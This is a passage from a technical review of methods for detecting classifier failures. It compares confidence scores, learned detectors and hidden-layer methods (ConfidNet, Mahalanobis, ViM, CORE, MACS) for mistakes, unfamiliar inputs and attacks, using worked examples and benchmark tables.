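A low c moves p′ towards the correct answer, which reduces the first term but increases the second. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.1. Lowering c from 1 (no hint) to 0.37 reduces the loss from 2.30 to 0.90. If the correct class already has a probability of 0.95, the same hint raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.52. The branch therefore learns to output a low c for inputs like those the classifier gets wrong.

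This method needs no OOD images or extra labels, but the network has to misclassify some of its training images. A large network can learn to classify them all correctly, and DeVries and Taylor found that the branch then starts giving low confidence to easy images. They cropped, flipped and partly masked the training images to keep some of them difficult.

They tested the branch on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images were a mixture of shrunken or cropped ImageNet photographs and scenes. The share of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% threshold fell from 41% with MSP to 29% with the branch on a DenseNet, from 36% to 23% on a wide ResNet, and from 42% to 19% on a VGG network. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

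Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, aimed to detect ordinary mistakes instead. Their detector, ConfidNet, is a separate network that leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. It learns to predict the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. If a photograph of a dog gets probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck, the MSP is 0.6 but ConfidNet's target is 0.3. A prediction is always right if this target is above 1/2 and always wrong if it is below 1 divided by the number of classes. The correct class of a new input is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates the target from the features, using five extra layers.

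ConfidNet's training target reflects how badly the classifier failed, as well as whether it was right or wrong. Training on right-or-wrong labels instead gave worse results on CIFAR-10. The gains over MSP were still modest. On VGG16 networks, ConfidNet reduced the share of mistakes accepted from 47.5% to 44.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.9% to 63.0% on CIFAR-100. AUROC rose by about 0.006 on both. Averaging the outputs over several passes with some neurons switched off achieved nearly the same AUROC without needing failure examples.

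The supply of mistakes limits ConfidNet too, and mistakes are harder to collect when the classifier is more accurate. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of held-out ones, so the training images yielded few mistakes. Corbière and colleagues therefore tried training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data. This made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. For a small network that classified handwritten digits with more than 97% accuracy, a measure of how precisely ConfidNet picked out mistakes fell from 57% to 33%. A tenth of that dataset is 6,000 images, so ConfidNet had fewer than 180 mistakes to learn from.

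Jaeger and colleagues included both ConfidNet and DeVries and Taylor's branch in a large comparison, where no method beat the softmax baselines across the range of datasets. They also used ConfidNet to show why judging a score by its ranking alone can mislead. Averaging over several passes can change which answers are right, so a score with a lower AUROC might still leave fewer undetected mistakes.

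### Learning how much each layer should count

The full Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues made the best-known early case for failure examples. It adds two steps to the basic distance score. The first changes every pixel by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the score:

adjusted input = x + ε × sign(gradient of the score with respect to x)

This adjustment tends to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly, but someone has to choose ε. The second step computes a score M_ℓ at each layer ℓ and combines them with a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts how likely an input is to be good:

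p(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + sum over layers of α_ℓ M_ℓ))

The regression learns the constant a and one weight α_ℓ per layer from inputs marked good or bad. A layer that doesn't help separate the good inputs from the bad ones gets a weight near zero.

Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 images each from the familiar and unfamiliar sets to choose ε and train the regression. The table shows the results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar set. "Detected" is the share of SVHN images rejected at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images.

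| Method | SVHN images detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| With the input adjustment | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| With weighted layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| With both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

Either step alone closed most of the gap. The input adjustment has only one number to tune, so the detector could benefit from the SVHN images without learning a complicated rule. But the conditions were close to ideal, because the tuning images came from the same source as the unfamiliar test images.

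### What happens when the failures change

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) object to the usual tests mainly because a deployed system may not encounter the same failures again. They argue that using one familiar and one unfamiliar dataset can give overly optimistic results, and propose using three: one of familiar inputs, one of outliers for tuning, and another of outliers for testing.

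Lee and colleagues ran a similar check. They tuned the same detector on ordinary images and on copies attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which alters all the pixels in a single step, and then tested it on OOD images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of SVHN images detected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

That was the worst result among 18 combinations of network, training set and unfamiliar set. Detection fell by less than 5 percentage points, or not at all, in 13 of them and by at least 20 points in the other five. The detector beat MSP in every case, including the worst one, where MSP detected only 20.3%. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, the untuned score detected 54.5%, tuning on attacks gave 75.8% and tuning on SVHN gave 96.4%. Failure examples of the wrong kind were often still useful in these tests, but there was no way to tell in advance when they would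 be.

Capelli and colleagues found a much more serious failure. They used CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and trained the regression over layers on images from either the unfamiliar set used in the test or the other unfamiliar set. The table compares the AUROCs of both versions with those of scores trained without OOD images.

| Method | Places365, VGG16 | Places365, ViT-B/16 | SVHN, VGG16 | SVHN, ViT-B/16 |
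|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted layers, trained on the same set | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Weighted layers, trained on the other set | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| MACS | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| MSP | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Rel-U | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

On ViT-B/16, the detector trained on SVHN had an AUROC of 0.03 on Places365, meaning it wrongly gave the unfamiliar image the higher score in about 97% of pairs. Reversing its ranking would have raised the AUROC to 0.97, but someone who could test it only on SVHN images would have had no reason to do so.

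A negative weight on one layer is enough to cause this. Suppose the regression combines an early and a late layer, and typical images have these invented scores:

| Images | Early layer | Late layer | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| SVHN | −4 | −14 | −10 |
| Places365 | −18 | −12 | 6 |

SVHN's house numbers are visually plain, so in an early layer they might lie closer to the class means than ordinary photographs do. A regression trained on SVHN would then give that layer's score a negative weight. With weights of −1 for the early layer and 1 for the later one, it separates SVHN from CIFAR-100 perfectly. Places365 images lie farther from the class means than CIFAR-100 images in both layers, so either layer alone would detect them. But the negative weight raises their combined score because they are far away in the early layer, and they score higher than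 the CIFAR-100 images.

The same procedure transferred well on VGG16, where the detector trained on SVHN kept its AUROC of 0.99 on Places365, compared with 0.85 for MACS. A developer who tested only VGG16 might reasonably have concluded that the choice of failure examples hardly mattered.

MACS never had the highest AUROC in the table, but its results stayed between 0.81 and 0.90. MSP's range was almost the same, so this comparison is better evidence for avoiding narrow failure examples than for using hidden layers. Avoiding failure examples doesn't guarantee a stable score, however. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance in the last features ranged from 0.45, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.97.

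Rel-U had a lower AUROC than MSP in all four tests. It learns which classes the network confuses on familiar images, and the network may not confuse the same classes on unfamiliar ones. Blur and noise may be less of a problem, because the correct class is still one the network can choose. Dadalto and colleagues found that Rel-U detected mistakes on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs better than DOCTOR did, even though Rel-U had learned only from uncorrupted photographs.

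Capelli and colleagues trained a detector, the regression over layers, to tell corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs from clean ones. On one network, VGG16, MACS separated the two about as well as this detector without having seen any corrupted photographs.

### Broader failure sets and lighter tuning

Supporters of training can reply that these tests used unusually narrow failure examples. A detector whose only failure examples are house numbers has little chance to learn what other unfamiliar images have in common. Capelli and colleagues' results on attacks fit this reply. When they trained the regression on three attacks and tested it on a fourth, its AUROC was at most 0.11 lower than when they trained it on the fourth. But the four attacks may be more alike than house numbers and scenes are.

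Adding more outliers doesn't always help either. OpenMix trains the classifier itself with an extra class for outliers and blends outlier images with ordinary ones. In tests by Dadalto and colleagues, this made ordinary mistakes harder to detect on all four combinations of network and dataset. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, for example, MSP accepted 57.5% of the mistakes after OpenMix training, compared with 32.7% after standard training.

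A detector trained on examples that cover a whole task can also miss some kinds of failure more than others. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a small model (a probe) to predict from a language model's hidden activations whether the language model's final answer would be right. Adding the probe's score to a text-based detector improved detection. But the probe detected near misses more often than failures classed as gaps in the model's capability.

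A second reply is to learn less from the failures, so that misleading examples do less harm. The mildest version uses the failures only to set the threshold. DeVries and Taylor did this with misclassified CIFAR-10 photographs in place of OOD images. They averaged two error rates, the share of familiar images rejected and the share of unfamiliar images accepted. Across their three networks, this average was between 9.1% and 10.9% with thresholds chosen on real OOD images, and between 10.6% and 12.7% with thresholds chosen on misclassified photographs.

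Shin and Kim learn one number more. Their combination of MSP with a feature distance first converts both values into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, then computes:

score = w × log(MSP percentile) + (1 − w) × log(distance percentile)

Here the distance percentile is low for images that lie unusually far from the training images of their predicted class. Known mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs determine the weight w, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Suppose w is 0.9 and an image has an MSP percentile of 0.5. The score is −0.69 if its distance percentile is also 0.5, and falls to −1.08 if its distance percentile is 0.01. An extreme distance can therefore lower the score, but for most images the ranking depends mainly on MSP. Because both weights are positive, the formula can't reverse a signal as the regression over layers can.

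Shin and Kim kept w fixed and tested the score on five networks and 77 sets of corrupted or naturally difficult photographs. It matched or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 cases on their main measure, which tracks the error rate among accepted answers. In the worst case, its AUROC was 0.0002 below MSP's. The average gains were also small (see the previous section), and the comparison didn't include ConfidNet or other trained branches. All the test photographs showed ImageNet classes, so the results don't show whether a weight learned from mistakes would also work on images of other classes.

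*ShiftGuard* (2026) tested a similar idea on a smaller scale, combining confidence and feature distance for a ResNet trained once on CIFAR-10. The differences from MSP were too small to interpret. The distance-based methods also failed to certify a target error rate of 5% from 250 labelled images, which suggests that even light tuning can require more labelled data than is available.

A third option is to choose the formula using measurements of the classifier itself. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that which detectors work best depends predictably on how the classifier arranges its features and how far the inputs have shifted. Its method measures how strongly the features show neural collapse, the clustering around class means described earlier, and uses this to recommend a shortlist of detectors. The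 method needs no OOD images for the new classifier and no advance knowledge of the shift. This weakens the claim that only failures can show which signals matter, although the recommendations still depend on how the detectors performed on OOD images with other classifiers.

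## Whether hidden layers hold information that the output loses

A score computed from hidden layers can improve on the output only if those layers contain information that the output lacks. Simple algebra shows that the last layer before the output often does. Showing that this extra information helps find unreliable predictions is harder, and Li and colleagues argue that it often can't help with new classes.

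### What the last multiplication removes

The output layer multiplies the features z by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b:

logits = Wz + b

If n is a direction for which Wn = 0, adding any multiple of n to the features leaves every logit unchanged. These directions make up the null space of W. MSP, DOCTOR and the energy score depend only on the logits, so changing the features along the null space does not affect them.

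Take a classifier with two classes and three features, whose logits are:

cat = z₁ − z₃

dog = z₂ − z₃

Adding the same number to all three features changes neither logit, so the null space is the direction (1, 1, 1).

| Input | Features | Cat logit | Dog logit | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 3.13 |
| B | (9, 7, 6) | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 3.13 |
| C | (0, −2, −3) | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 3.13 |

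If all the training photographs of cats have features close to those of A, then B and C are very unusual, but no score based on the output can distinguish them from A.

If a network has more features than classes, its null space has at least as many dimensions as the difference. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so the output layer discards at least 1,048 dimensions. For Swin-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, the minimum is only 24. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, fewer than the number of classes, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. In that case, the full list of logits determines the features exactly. A score such as MSP still reduces the 1,000 logits to one number, and the output matrix may shrink some feature directions so much that they barely affect that number.

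Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, pointed out that the same loss can occur at every layer with fewer outputs than inputs. Later layers cannot recover the information that an earlier one removes. In their example, covering a photograph in noise changes the image greatly but not the network's output, which is the reverse of an adversarial input.

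Their score is the share of the feature vector's length that lies outside the null space. It is 0.47 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.60 for C, so a rule that rejects low values would catch B and miss C. They built the score into the training of a small network and tested it with five CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and the other five as unfamiliar. The score beat several dedicated outlier detectors but not the nearest-neighbour distance.

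### ViM and CORE

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the logits with a part of the features that the training data hardly use. ViM needs no failure examples and works as follows:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the constants b drop out of the logits.
2. Find the directions in which the shifted training features extend furthest. Wang and colleagues kept 512 directions for ViT-B/16 and 1,000 for BiT, a large convolutional network.
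3. For a new input, measure the length r of the part of its features outside those directions.
4. Multiply r by a constant α, the average largest logit in the training data divided by the average r.

The result, αr, serves as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class, and ViM rejects inputs for which this class gets a high softmax probability. This ranks inputs in the same order as:

score = energy score − αr

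Suppose the average largest logit is 3 and the average r is 1, so α is 3. Two inputs that each have logits of 3 and 1 have the same energy score, 3.13. If r is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second, their ViM scores are 0.13 and −2.87.

ViM also works on a network like ViT-B/16 because it doesn't use the null space itself. The directions it measures may have some effect on the logits. The table gives its AUROC with ImageNet as the familiar set, and the averages cover four unfamiliar sets.

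| Score | BiT, Textures | BiT, iNaturalist | BiT, average | ViT-B/16, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.773 | 0.894 |
| Energy score | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 | 0.949 |
| Length r alone | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 | 0.929 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.960 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.962 |

On BiT, the length r was far better than the output scores at detecting Textures and clearly worse at detecting iNaturalist, whose images had the smallest average r of the four sets. The images in ImageNet-O, another of the four sets, were chosen because they fool detectors, so this set may make the output scores look weaker than they are. Without that set, ViM's average lead over the energy score on BiT is still about 0.10.

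On ViT-B/16, the lead was only 0.013. The smaller number of features might be one reason. Another is that this network had already been trained on a much larger image collection, and its energy score left little room for improvement.

CORE splits the features differently. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, take the weight vector w of the predicted class and separate the part of the features that points along it:

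part along w = (z · w / ‖w‖²) w

residual = z − part along w

For each class, CORE averages the residuals of the training inputs to get a typical direction. It computes the cosine similarity between a new input's residual and the typical direction of its predicted class. It then puts this cosine and the energy score on a common scale, using their means and standard deviations on training data, and adds them.

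In the three-feature example, the weight vector for cat is (1, 0, −1) and the residual of A is (2.5, 2, 2.5). If A is a typical cat, the cosine with A's residual is 0.998 for B's residual and −0.97 for C's. CORE therefore detects C but misses B, whose residual is three times as long as A's but points in almost the same direction. ViM has the opposite limitation, because it measures a length and does not account for which class the input resembles.

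The classifier discards the residual only when computing the logit of the predicted class, although Yang and colleagues describe the residual as everything the classifier discards. For example, the residual of A contributes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 to the dog logit. CORE's results are therefore evidence that the features contain more information than the energy score uses, but weaker evidence that this extra information lies in the null space.

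CORE was tested on three convolutional networks and two transformers, each with eight unfamiliar datasets. The table gives the average AUROC. "Scaled Mahalanobis" uses features scaled to length 1, as in Mahalanobis++.

| Network and training data | Energy score | CORE's cosine alone | ViM | Scaled Mahalanobis | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
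| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.785 | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.867 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.774 | 0.841 | 0.843 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.907 |

CORE beat the energy score on all five networks, by 0.018 to 0.067. Its lead over the scaled Mahalanobis distance was much less consistent. A method that adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances did better than CORE on both CIFAR-100 networks, with 0.877 and 0.851, but fell to 0.712 on ViT-B/16. Part of that drop came from limiting every method to about 13 training images per ImageNet class. With the full training set, the combined-distance method reached 0.837 on ViT-B/16 and CORE reached 0.851.

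Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the two parts of the features being at right angles, which they expect to make the two scores fail on different inputs. But scores computed from perpendicular parts can still be correlated. On the wide ResNet, the two scores had a correlation of 0.49 on familiar images.

The averages also obscure a weakness on inputs that closely resemble the training classes. On the hardest near-OOD sets, CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 networks and SSB-hard for the ImageNet networks, CORE had a lower AUROC than the energy score for four of the five networks. With ResNet-50 on SSB-hard, CORE scored 0.676 and the energy score 0.703. CORE improved on the energy score only for Swin-B. The part of the features that CORE adds was therefore least useful when the unfamiliar classes were most like the familiar ones.

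### Why a classifier might not notice a new class

Li and colleagues think that this kind of failure follows from how classifiers learn. Training encourages a network to learn features that separate its own classes, but not other features. An input from a new class may share the features the network learned. Even if its features differ, the directions in which they differ depend on the new class, which nobody knows in advance. A distance score measures how unusual an input's features are, and MSP measures how much probability the network assigns to its top label, but neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different source.

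They demonstrated feature overlap with a ResNet-18 trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). It classified about 95% of the test images correctly. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and when the network was given images of dogs, their features almost completely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

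To see how common such overlap is, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of real familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier the Oracle because it is trained on unfamiliar images, which are not available when a detector is fitted only on ordinary data. Its remaining error is an estimate of the error that no score based on these features could remove. The familiar set was ImageNet, and the hardest unfamiliar set was ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand.

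This error fell slowly as networks got larger. The largest of the 12 networks compared, ViT-G/14, was trained on 142 million unlabeled images, but its Oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points below 100%. Existing scores did considerably worse than the Oracle on the same features.

Much of that second gap came from directions that don't help detect the unfamiliar images but still add to the distance. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average over two ResNets and two vision transformers. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the Oracle.

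Li and colleagues selected the 32 best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD with a small vision transformer, but the same 32 made the detector significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are both designed to reduce the influence of unhelpful directions using only ordinary data. On the vision transformers, they detected ImageNet-OOD barely better than the plain distance did, or worse.

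These results don't favour the output scores, because the logits are computed from the same features. If a dog's features match those of a cat, its logits do too. In another of their tests, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs "truck" with the same confidence it had for real trucks. Averaged over 14 networks and three unfamiliar sets, MSP accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold. It also separated ambiguous images poorly from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6 when the good inputs were ImageNet photographs that fit several labels and the unfamiliar ones came from ImageNet-OOD.

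Training on failure examples did not remove the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "other" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a broad set of outliers improved detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of classes it knew.

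### When a better fit detects worse

Li and colleagues found that modeling the training features more accurately can make detection worse. They took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector, fitted to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The model fit the training features less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

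Their one-feature example shows how this is possible. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow the same curve centred at 2. Scoring inputs by their closeness to the true centre of the familiar inputs, 0, gives an AUROC of 0.86. If the model wrongly places that centre far below 0, smaller values score as more trustworthy, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

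The wrong model does better because its error happens to match the side where the unfamiliar inputs lie. If they lay around −2 instead, the accurate model would still have an AUROC of 0.86, but the wrong model's would fall to 0.08. Fitting the training data well is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know the direction of the failures, although it isn't the best choice for any particular direction.

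*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) generalizes this point. If familiar and unfamiliar features are Gaussian with the same covariance, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector depends only on the scaled distance between their means. The detector can't give more weight to the useful direction because it is fitted only on familiar inputs.

Balachandran also explains why treating all directions alike can help. If unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in directions with high variance, dividing by the variance shrinks the useful differences and amplifies noise in other directions. In four tests, directions that contained at most 0.5% of the actual difference received between 9% and 27% of the distance's separating weight. Moving partway towards treating all directions alike improved the AUROC in most tests, by up to 0.08.

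ViM's success on Textures suggests the opposite, since the useful differences there lay in directions along which the training data hardly varied. Together, the two results support Li and colleagues' point that a rule for choosing directions can suit one kind of unfamiliar input and be wrong for another.

### How much of the objection holds

The Oracle doesn't set a strict limit, because it is a linear classifier and can only separate familiar and unfamiliar features with a flat boundary, while a distance score can use a curved one. Suppose familiar inputs lie near 0 along some feature and unfamiliar ones lie near −5 and 5 in equal numbers. Even the best linear classifier then ranks the inputs no better than guessing, but distance from 0 separates the two groups perfectly. Some of the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible may therefore be reducible, though they are right that no score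 can separate features that coincide.

The claim that classifiers learn only what separates their own classes is also too strong for real networks. CORE's cosine was higher for familiar than for unfamiliar images on all five networks, by 0.05 to 0.09 on the convolutional ones and by about 0.3 on the transformers. These networks kept information about their classes beyond what the logit of the predicted class requires. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pre-training on many classes because it gives a network more varied features. They found that networks improved sharply when the pre-training data included the images later used as unfamiliar, although it is debatable whether such images still count as unfamiliar.

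Balachandran's measurements suggest that detectors are often limited more by a lack of unfamiliar examples to learn from than by a lack of information. Balachandran compared detectors fitted on ordinary data with a linear classifier also trained on labelled unfamiliar inputs, using image, text and document networks. In most of the 19 settings, the classifier used about 77 measurements of how the last features react when parts of the network are switched off or disturbed. It beat the best detector by 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in most near-OOD tests. The gap was 0.29 for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the hardest case.

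A direct test on the last features gave a similarly large gap. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances reached 0.635. The features contained the information needed to tell the two datasets apart, but neither distance gave it enough weight.

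Some apparent failures also come from badly built tests. Balachandran examined a test of a document classifier that used memos as the unfamiliar class, even though the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. The detector's AUROC was 0.33 because it correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.91. A check of 24 standard pairs of image sets found no such error.

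### Earlier layers, mistakes and attacks

Li and colleagues tested only the output and the features from the last hidden layer. Earlier layers may still contain information that later layers remove, so these results don't limit what scores that use the whole network can detect. For example, a network whose last hidden layer doesn't distinguish cats from dogs may still distinguish them in a middle layer.

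There is good evidence that earlier layers contain useful information. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained classifiers on different layers using a few labelled images from shifted data. Across six datasets, classifiers on the best intermediate layer were generally more accurate than those on the last layer. Their accuracy measures whether the network could still assign the right label, which is a different task from detecting the shift. Finding the best layer also required shifted examples.

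*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested detection directly on the layers of a ResNet-18. Early layers seemed better for detecting altered versions of familiar images, while the best layers for detecting new classes were on average closer to the output. But some layers that separated familiar and unfamiliar images well ranked them in reverse, with the unfamiliar images scored as more trustworthy. Someone without examples of failures wouldn't know to reverse the ranking.

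Whether adding intermediate layers helps also depends on the formula used to compute the score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) added them to several scores on a vision transformer. This improved the nearest-neighbour distance and a score based on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a long list. The relative Mahalanobis score got worse in some cases. Wang and colleagues found a much larger drop with the plain Mahalanobis distance on BiT, where adding lower layers reduced the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.56.

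De la Jara and colleagues got weak results from single early layers, but these results probably underestimate how much information those layers hold, because the output stage they applied was trained only on the last layer. They also found that the best combination of layers differed between familiar datasets, which again makes a fixed rule hard to justify.

The many-layer Mahalanobis detector from the previous section is a partial counterexample, since the layer weights it learned from house numbers also worked on scenes with VGG16, though not with ViT-B/16. Using earlier layers may therefore avoid the loss of information, but it adds more directions, and the detector must still choose among them.

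The objection is weak for detecting ordinary mistakes. These inputs belong to the classes the network was trained to separate, so its features should contain much of the relevant information. Hidden layers may still add little to MSP on this task, because the information that the output loses can be irrelevant to whether the answer is right.

Li and colleagues did not test attacks, which are a different case. To change an answer from "cat" to "dog", an attacker has to raise the dog logit above the cat logit. The rest of the features may still look like a cat's, or like no class at all, and a hidden-layer score could then detect the mismatch. But an attacker who knows how the score is computed can try to change those features as well.

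## Whether one score can serve all three tasks

Ordinary mistakes, unfamiliar inputs and attacks affect a network differently, and a score that detects one can miss another. MSP is good at ranking correct predictions above ordinary mistakes, while a distance score responds to unusual features whether or not the prediction is correct. MACS is meant to detect all three with one score. Other researchers have worked out what such a score would have to measure, and some prefer to use two.

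### The case for a single score

Capelli and colleagues argue that a detector should handle every kind of failure, because choosing a specialized detector for an input requires knowing what is wrong with it, and that isn't known in advance when a classifier is in use.

A single score is simple to set up because it needs only one threshold, chosen from ordinary labelled inputs. An auditor then has one rule to check. Each additional detector adds another threshold and more false alarms. If three detectors each reject a different 5% of the correct predictions, together they reject 15%.

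Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that a system may not need to tell the failures apart. If it rejects both misclassified and unfamiliar photographs, and every rejected input gets the same treatment, the score only needs to separate correct predictions from everything else. But a hospital might want a second opinion on an ambiguous scan and a security check on a manipulated one, and a single score would not be enough to choose between them.

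### One threshold for every failure

Capelli and colleagues tested MACS under these conditions. For each score, they set one threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly classified CIFAR-100 test photographs, then applied it to ordinary mistakes, corrupted photographs at five strengths, the two unfamiliar sets and four attacks. The table shows the share of these inputs that passed, averaged within each kind. The last row is the average over the eleven tests other than ordinary mistakes.

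| Inputs | VGG16: MACS | Feature squeezing | MSP | ViT-B/16: MACS | Feature squeezing | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 63% | 76% | 65% | 55% | 75% | 57% |
| Corrupted photographs | 67% | 77% | 74% | 70% | 82% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar images | 45% | 57% | 54% | 37% | 36% | 42% |
| Attacks | 59% | 36% | 54% | 39% | 36% | 50% |
| Average of eleven tests | 60% | 58% | 63% | 53% | 57% | 60% |

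Capelli and colleagues report 60% for feature squeezing on VGG16, but that matches the average with ordinary mistakes included. Averaging their figures over the same eleven tests used for the other scores gives 58%. Feature squeezing is therefore slightly ahead of MACS on VGG16, mostly because of its results on the attacks, which it was designed to catch, but behind MACS on ViT-B/16.

More than half of these inputs still pass, whichever of the three scores the system uses. The advantage of MACS is that it ranked among the best three of seven scores in every test on both networks. Those tests included detecting ordinary mistakes, three quarters of which feature squeezing missed.

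The averages need careful interpretation because five of the eleven tests use corrupted photographs, and Capelli and colleagues did not remove those the network still classified correctly. A score is therefore penalized for accepting a slightly blurred photograph of a cat that the network labels correctly, although a user would probably want that answer. The highest rates for MACS, 79% on VGG16 and 81% on ViT-B/16, come from the mildest corruption, where such cases should be most common.

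Excluding the corrupted photographs changes the comparison. MACS then has an advantage on ViT-B/16 but almost none on VGG16. If ordinary mistakes, unfamiliar images and attacks count equally, MACS accepts 44% of them on ViT-B/16, and the other two scores accept just under 50%. On VGG16, all three accept between 55% and 58%.

### What an ideal score measures

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible rule for a system that faces both ordinary mistakes and OOD inputs. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives a rule of the same form and spells out how it depends on the penalties assigned to different outcomes.

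The rule compares the expected cost of answering with the expected cost of rejecting. It uses two properties of an input:

- r is the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong, assuming that the input is in-distribution.
- g is the density ratio, which measures how common such an input is among OOD inputs compared with in-distribution ones. If g is 2, it is twice as common among OOD inputs.

Suppose that a wrong answer on an in-distribution input costs 1, any answer on an OOD input costs C, and rejecting an in-distribution input costs t. Rejecting an OOD input costs nothing. If a share π of all inputs is OOD, then for every in-distribution input of a given kind, the system receives g × π/(1 − π) OOD inputs of the same kind. Answering all of them costs r + C × g × π/(1 − π), and rejecting them costs t. The system should therefore reject when this risk is greater than t:

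risk = r + weight × g

weight = C × π / (1 − π)

The ideal score is the negative of this risk, which is a single number, so one score is enough in principle. But the weight depends on how harmful OOD inputs are and how often they occur, and neither can be determined from the network or its training data.

For example, input A might be an ambiguous but ordinary photograph, with an error chance of 0.4 and a density ratio of 0.1. Input B might get a confident prediction but be more typical of OOD inputs, with an error chance of 0.05 and a density ratio of 2.

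| | Risk of A | Risk of B | Reject first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.05 | 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.405 | 0.05 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.15 | A |
| Weight 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05 | B |

A weight of 0.05 fits a system that receives one OOD input for every twenty in-distribution ones and treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If answering an OOD input is ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the weight rises to 0.5. A and B switch order at a weight of about 0.18, so the same two inputs to the same classifier can require opposite rankings in two workplaces.

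This kind of conflict occurs in the earlier two-point example, where MSP and the Mahalanobis distance reject different points first. With a weight of 0, only the chance of error matters, and MSP is ideal if the probabilities are exact. With a very large weight, only the density ratio matters, as in pure OOD detection. A fixed formula such as MACS must also rank ambiguous familiar inputs against unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies confidently, but it has no weight for the user to adjust.

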